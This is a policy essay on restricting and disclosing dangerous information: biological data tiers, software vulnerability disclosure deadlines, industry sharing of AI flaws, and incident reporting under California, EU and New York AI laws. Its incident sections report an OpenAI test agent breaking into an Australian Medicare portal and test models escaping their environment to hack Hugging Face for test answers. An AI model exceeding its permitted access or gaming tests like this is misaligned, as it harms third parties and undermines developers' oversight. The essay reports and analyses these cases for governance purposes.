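The IBBIS scheme covers the material behind one paper. Since then, several groups have proposed wider systems that would restrict biological information according to how dangerous it is. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in 2026, calls on governments, research funders and others to limit access to the narrow set of pathogen data that could most help someone misuse AI. It recommends that almost all other biological data stay open and that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

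The argument for controlling data as well as AI models rests partly on an experiment with Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in genetic sequences. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, and it became better at predicting their sequences. If the data are public, a skilled person can undo the precaution. The proposal also seems limited, because many pathogen sequences have been public for years and nobody can recall the copies, so restrictions would work best on data that scientists have yet to produce.

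*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes grading AI tools by risk and using a tool's risk level to determine who could use it. Developers would need criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and ways to verify them. The paper was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. NTI's summary, published under the same title, lists equitable access as a principle alongside security, which addresses the difficulty that an unknown laboratory might have with a committee in Geneva.

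*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats the two proposals as complementary. Either one would probably achieve little alone, because people could get around a restricted dataset by downloading a model trained on it, and around a restricted model by training another on the same data.

Such controls may also slow useful work. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering biology research group EBRC, argues that restrictions should be proportionate because the tools could greatly help vaccine development, farming and medicine. A later EBRC memo, Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly to increase data sharing. American data on people, crops, livestock and pathogens are scattered among separate holders in incompatible formats, and a common system with graded access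 could persuade some holders to share their data.

Anyone who grades data will face the disagreement that split the board in 2012. In its report that November the board listed four features that might justify restricting a flu study:

- The work produces a strain that could do substantial harm.
- The danger is near-term.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the results with little further information and with skills and equipment that are easy to obtain.

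The list is sensible, but the majority and the dissenters had disagreed about the last item after reading the same manuscript. The board conceded in the report that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". Its opinion of Fouchier's paper had changed within about four months, which supports regular reassessment and suggests that a yearly review might sometimes be too slow.

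The proposal in *Science* would give much of this work to governments and research funders. They have the money and the authority to enforce a grade, but they would often be grading research they had paid for. Keim made the same objection to the 2012 funding policy, which did not require anyone without a stake in the projects to review them.

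## Software flaws: who is told before the fix

The Microsoft team told the public about a weakness only after telling the DNA manufacturers who could fix it. This is normal practice in software security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. It usually includes a deadline after which the finder publishes even if nobody has fixed the flaw. The biology schemes have no such deadline. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws much faster than people could fix them, and two prominent finders responded by shortening their deadlines.

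### From private report to public notice

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular office printer lets strangers read the documents sent to it.

1. The researcher sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and states when the details will become public.
2. An embargo begins, during which everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to stay silent.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, which is a correction to the software. If other companies use the same code, they may join the embargo so that they can prepare patches too.
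4. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, often under a catalogue number (a CVE) so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes a few weeks later so that customers have time to install the patch.

Customers suffer most of the damage if someone exploits a flaw, so the software's maker may have less reason than they do to hurry. A deadline for publishing the flaw gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, put the deadline in its first message to the maker. Under the terms in Google Project Zero (2019), the team's report became public after 90 days or, if the maker released a fix sooner, 30 days after the fix.

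Finders make exceptions to their deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maker 14 extra days if it is making progress, and cuts the target to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If a maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and makers.

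The finder sets all these terms. A maker can ask for more time but generally can't appeal if the finder refuses. The maker's customers have no say, even though early publication would expose them.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

During an embargo, a report may pass through dozens of organisations, and each needs to know how widely it can share the report. Many use the labels in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard from FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

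| Label | Who the recipient may share it with |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody. At a meeting, only those present may know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the same community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

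The *Traffic Light Protocol* guidance from NCSC, New Zealand's cyber security agency, gives an example of the RED label. The agency learns of a serious data breach that a large organisation hasn't disclosed, and shares the details in a meeting with specific members of that organisation's security team.

The protocol is easy to use because it covers only how widely information may be shared. Recipients need no clearance, and labels have no end date or appeal process. FIRST says that the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and that its labels are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. The protocol also lets a source use RED or AMBER to protect an organisation's reputation, which the US classification order does not accept as a reason for secrecy.

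### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began telling the public about flaws within about a week of reporting them to the maker. Willis (2025) explains that the team would publish the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withhold the technical details and anything else it thought would materially help someone find the flaw.

The policy was mainly for companies further down the supply chain. A chip company may fix its software months before phone makers include the fix in their own updates, and phone owners stay exposed in the meantime. An early notice lets a phone maker ask its supplier about the fix and lets outsiders measure how long the fix takes to reach users.

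A typical entry in *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list, records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 about "macOS Frameworks", with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The entry lets the public know that the secret exists, but it also creates an attention hazard, because attackers can learn from it where somebody has recently found something. Willis answers that nobody should be surprised that software has flaws. That is persuasive for a product as large as macOS, but less so for a small program that an AI model could search all of in an afternoon.

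### Meltdown and Spectre

Some flaws affect so many products that an embargo has to include much of an industry. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in processor design, later known as Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's private data. Other researchers found the same flaws independently. The flaws affected most of the world's computers and many of its phones.

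Operating-system makers had to change central parts of their software, so 90 days was too short. Project Zero made a rare exception (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026), and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

During the second half of 2017, large operating-system and cloud companies also learned of the flaws. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, and those of its relative OpenBSD complained that nobody had told them. Smaller cloud companies complained that they had received little or no warning, although they were protecting customers against the same flaws as Amazon and Google.

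The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told any US agency. The Department of Homeland Security said it had learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them. Critics feared that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws through the companies, but no evidence emerged that it had, and Alibaba denied passing anything on.

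The embargo ended six days early. Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, and observers had noticed them making a large, hurried change with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted an explanation of why his company's chips didn't need the change, which strongly hinted at the problem. The Register, a technology news site, reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, before some of the patches were ready.

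No recipient had to reveal the flaw for it to become known, because the repair work was visible. An embargo on openly developed software may therefore fail even if everyone keeps the secret.

Exclusion can also lead to bad public advice. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that advises the public on software flaws, learned of Meltdown and Spectre when everyone else did. It first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed the advice to installing updates. With a few days' warning, it would probably have given the right advice the first time.

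### When a government learns first

A government that receives early warning of a software flaw may want to exploit it as well as fix it. The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so a company has some reason to hesitate before telling the US government.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with software flaws its agencies discover or acquire. A public charter has governed the process since November 2017. An agency with a newly found flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other departments, including Commerce, State and Homeland Security, normally have five working days to respond. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. They weigh these against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and any harm to American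 companies and foreign relations. If the departments can't agree, they vote, and a department that objects can take the dispute higher. When they choose disclosure, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven working days. Once a year, they review the flaws they have kept secret.

The charter is a good example of Thompson's public rule for keeping secrets, but it has a large gap. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw, so an agency that buys information about a flaw may have promised never to reveal it. Outsiders also can't tell how the board uses its discretion. A report made public in 2025 said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

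Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and apparently told Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt organisations around the world, including English hospitals that had not installed the patch.

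Chinese law requires makers to tell the government about flaws much earlier. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had two days from learning of a flaw to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rules also restrict publication before a fix and forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the reporting system passes reports on to bodies that include China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

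The ministry has shown that it expects to be told about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in much of the world's software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

If Intel repeated its 2017 embargo today and told Lenovo about a flaw in Lenovo's computers, Lenovo would probably have to inform China's industry ministry within two days. Intel would have to choose between leaving Lenovo's customers without a prompt fix and letting the Chinese government learn of the flaw months before the public.

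### The flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan. In its original announcement, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it withheld the details.

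The partners searched their own software and had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by May, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. An Anthropic spokeswoman, quoted by Tech Brew, said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that everyone else still depended on what the partners chose to pass on, and that most financial regulators had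 been outside the programme.

The head start is easiest to defend for companies such as Apple and Microsoft, because their patches protect everyone who uses their products. JPMorgan's repairs to its own systems mainly protect JPMorgan and its customers. A smaller bank with similar weaknesses got no head start, and until May a partner that found a weakness in its own systems wasn't free to warn a bank that shared it.

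Anthropic itself searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and use and which volunteers often maintain. Each possible flaw went to one of six outside security firms, which tried to reproduce it, judged its severity and wrote a report for the maintainers. Anthropic publishes running totals for Mythos Preview and its other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
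|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know of every patch. It gave the same two explanations in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws (about 14%), but it also admitted that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

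Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. These accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing considerate, although here it was reporting complaints about its own work. Maintainers had complained publicly about AI-generated reports before Mythos. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that the project would stop paying for flaw reports after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI.

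Review by outside firms keeps false reports away from maintainers, and the firms confirmed 94% of what they checked. But the review is slow, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without it. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Some maintainers probably spent time reading about the same flaw twice.

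### Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings, most of which are still secret. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, an entry consists only of a date and a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches.

A toy version works with pencil and paper. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26. Start at zero and, for each letter of a word, multiply the running total by 31, add the letter's number and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. The word LOCK gives 12, then 387, then 36 and finally 130. A researcher who has found a flaw in an electronic lock publishes "130" in March. In June, after the fix, she reveals the word LOCK, and anyone can check that it gives 130. If she claimed the word was LOOK, the result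 would be 502 instead of 130.

This toy is easy to cheat. It has only 997 possible results, so she could search for another word that also gives 130, and an outsider could try likely words until one fitted. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. The hashed document includes a full description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, which is far too much for an outsider to guess.

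Once Anthropic has sent its report, it adds the severity to the ledger, and when the disclosure period ends it names the project and publishes the document. Project Zero's list names the product immediately but gives readers nothing to check later. Naming the product early is more useful to a phone maker waiting for a supplier's fix, but Anthropic's method gives attackers less help.

A hash proves only that the document existed when the hash became public. It does not prove that the finding is correct or that the ledger lists every finding. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash became public, so a sceptic needs a saved copy of the page to check the timing.

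The ledger still lets outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps to its deadlines. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked about three weeks after it appeared, and reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten unrevealed findings were already more than 90 days old and 168 more would reach that age within a month. He estimated that reporting all of the roughly 23,000 candidates would take about 2.4 years at the initial pace, though many would be rejected on review. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

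### Shorter deadlines

The same month, Project Zero and Anthropic both concluded that 90 days was too long. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo. Project Zero was also finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, which left little time to negotiate with makers over each one.

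Rediscovery can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any week. Their chance of finding it within 90 days is then about 23%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, they have about a 74% chance of finding it within 90 days and a 36% chance within 30. Some evidence suggests that rediscovery has increased. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company receives 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023, although part of that rise may reflect a larger number of reports overall.

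Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving sooner. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets deadlines of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure or technical standards. Flaws in the mathematics of encryption can take even longer to fix.

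Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether the deadline should depend on a flaw's severity. Project Zero argues that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Waiting to publish a severe flaw can do more harm, but so can publishing it before it is fixed, and on that reasoning a single deadline makes sense. But a maker with too few programmers has to decide what to fix first, and Anthropic's two deadlines at least push it towards the worst flaws. Makers warned Project Zero that a harsh uniform deadline could lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others.

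Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about when to publish the details of a flaw once a patch is out. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day delay because, it says, attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full details. If Project Zero is right, the delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed, though it may still hinder less skilled attackers.

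Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers might eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will include a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible, and agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. That may help more than the deadline does, because a volunteer with 40 unread reports can't fix the flaws faster just because the details will become public sooner.

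### The agreement between AI developers

AI models also have flaws. Some prompts defeat their safeguards, for instance, and the same prompt often works on several companies' models. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws that could compromise a model, threats such as attempts to access one without authorisation, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a developer could tell the other members if it discovered that its model could help make a biological weapon.

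The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or tests. This restriction addresses the worry that a rival would use shared safety information for profit, provided that someone can detect a breach.

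According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared information about security flaws and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and have made their models safer as a result. The Forum gives no figures and names no flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, said it was unclear how the sharing is implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares such information with other companies.

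Sharing is voluntary, and by May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. It planned to include other developers but had not yet done so, which means people whom a member's model refuses can still try another developer's model. The Forum also wants to ensure that sharing a problem with other members doesn't trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because such a duty might lead companies to share less. That is a reasonable fear, but the exemption could let six competitors know about a serious danger while the government doesn't.

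Unlike software disclosure, the agreement sets no deadline for making a warning public. A printer maker that ignores a report knows that the finder will eventually publish it. If a Forum member ignores a warning about its model, the other members may know, but the published terms don't require anyone to tell the public.

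## AI safety laws: what regulators see and what the public sees

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose which dangers to tell one another about. Since 2025, California and the European Union have made some disclosure mandatory. Companies that train the most capable models must publish some of their risk information, send more of it to a regulator, and report serious incidents by a deadline. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027.

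### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

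A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can put the information about the release in the system card.

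The company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not on the list. In the sentence imagined earlier, a trick got dangerous requests past a biology classifier, and managers had known about it since March. The company could black out the trick, but it would have no obvious ground for removing "since March".

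However, the law asks only for a summary of the assessment, so the company could leave the sentence out. The duty to give reasons applies to redactions, and leaving something out of a summary probably doesn't count as one. The company also doesn't have to send the full text to the state. Keeping it for five years mainly helps an investigator who already has a reason to ask for it.

The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives two kinds of confidential document. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries matter because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only at release. Within the office, only staff with "a specific need to know" may read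 the summaries.

The second is a report of a "critical safety incident", which must fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

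Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature reasoned that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so the office may find it hard to describe an incident usefully without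 revealing which company was involved.

SB 53 does fairly well on Dennis Thompson's test, which requires the rule for keeping secrets to be public. Anyone can read the grounds for redaction and learn that the confidential summaries exist. But the law gives outsiders no way to appeal a redaction.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but must then show by other means that it complies with the Act.

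The EU's regulator sees far more than California's. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must give the Commission's AI Office its full "Model Report" by the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers the relevant test results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, the safeguards and their limitations, and, in outline, how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. It also includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

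The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops the company from picking flattering examples, but if 10% of a test's transcripts showed a serious problem, five random transcripts would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). Thirty transcripts would do so about 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and it probably should for the most dangerous subjects.

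The developer may not redact the Model Report unless a national security law requires it to. That exception could matter a great deal for American companies, because American law might forbid them to show officials in Brussels the results of classified tests that US agencies ran on their models.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and material that would weaken safeguards. The Code doesn't require them to say what they removed or why, so an ordinary reader may learn less about the cuts than a reader in California would. But the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report and notice if it is misleading, which Cal OES can't do because it has no full report.

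Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials who handle this information to protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

A journalist could still request a Model Report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. That override does not apply if the Commission refuses on grounds of public security.

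The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

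The reporting period starts as soon as the company reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report includes a root-cause analysis, with the inputs that led the model to act as it did. An attacker could use some of that detail, which is a good reason to keep the report confidential.

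### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It still differs from California's law on timing, requiring developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, members of the public can also report incidents. Private individuals can't sue under the act, notes IRMI, an insurance publisher.

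Lawmakers dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection from earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState also reports that large developers will pay assessments to fund oversight, a sensible answer to the complaint that regulators lack staff.

Illinois took the same approach in SB 315. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

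| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | Safety plans and transparency reports |
| What the regulator also gets | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Full Model Report; incident reports | Incident reports |
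| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Department of Financial Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly for staff who work on serious risks | Under the EU's general directive | None in the act itself |
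| In force | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | From January 2027 |

### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which its agents looked up answers to questions about Australia. One agent, researching medical spending, broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave the Australian parliament at a senator's request.

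The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

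By 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented an OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government medical statistics portal. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not report it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the break-in by then.

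On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

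News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the break-in for the first 54 days, then took 29 days to send the email. The Australian government took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline could have shortened only OpenAI's 29-day delay in sending the email.

SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report of the incident, because there were no deaths, no stolen model weights and no catastrophe. The agent got around an Australian server's controls, which is different from deceiving OpenAI.

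Cal OES had already interpreted the law narrowly in a more serious case. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the intrusion lasted several days, involved thousands of actions and reached accounts on other online services. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

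At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that this attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed that three of the four kinds of incident didn't apply and doubted that the fourth did. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public anyway.

Even if SB 53 had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it to Cal OES. The law lets Cal OES pass incident reports to federal and state bodies but doesn't mention foreign governments.

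The EU Code comes closer, because it gave OpenAI until about 17 August to tell the AI Office about the break-in if it was a "serious cybersecurity breach". But the Code doesn't define "serious", and the agent obtained only statistics and technical files. It is also unclear how far the duty applies when an internal agent breaks into an Australian server. The Code covers a model's "entire" lifecycle and includes versions with few safeguards, so OpenAI couldn't claim an exemption only because the agent was internal. Still, the notice would have gone to Brussels. Article 78 would have allowed, but not required, the Commission to share the details with Australian regulators under a confidentiality agreement.

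New York's law was not yet in force, and its 72-hour notice would have gone to the state's own regulator. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its breach reporting rules generally require the organisation that holds the data or runs the system to report. In this case, that organisation didn't know about the intrusion. An Australian taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, but a prosecution wouldn't create a duty to report future intrusions.

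Apparently, none of these laws required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. They require developers to report to their own regulator, but the owner of the damaged system needs the information most urgently. US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn the intended victim of a violent attack, even a foreigner, and there is a good case for giving AI developers a similar duty. While OpenAI checked its facts, any attacker could still have exploited the portal's flaw. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later, and it could have called the agency instead of using a tip-off inbox.

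The first 54 days are harder to address, because every deadline starts when the company finds out. In August 2026, the month its review uncovered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI proposed an amendment to SB 53 that would help. Developers would have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* links the proposal to the Hugging Face attack, but the wording fits the Medicare case just as well. The passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring but doesn't mention telling the third party.

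### When a report is false or missing

All these laws rely on the company to write the report. If it writes a false report or none at all, its own staff are the most likely to know.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

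The transparency ground may be more useful than the danger ground. The transparency rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A tester who knows that the company never ran a test described in its system card can report the false statement without showing that the model is dangerous. This partly addresses the problem that even a reader with full access can't find the results of a test that nobody ran.

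Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports each quarter, except those accused in a report. If a punished employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

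Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who qualify for its whistleblower protection. An engineer who maintains servers and sees an agent attacking an Australian website might not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't cover reports to journalists, outside evaluators or foreign governments, so an OpenAI safety researcher who wanted to tell the Australian government about the portal in August couldn't have relied on it.

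European protection is broader in some respects. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and in limited circumstances it protects people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In New York, employees have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports to public bodies about illegal or dangerous conduct.

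Secrecy also limits what the public learns from whistleblowers. Employees' reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. This helps hide whistleblowers' identities, which may encourage people to come forward, but it also hides the identities of the companies they report.

### Whether anyone can check the reports

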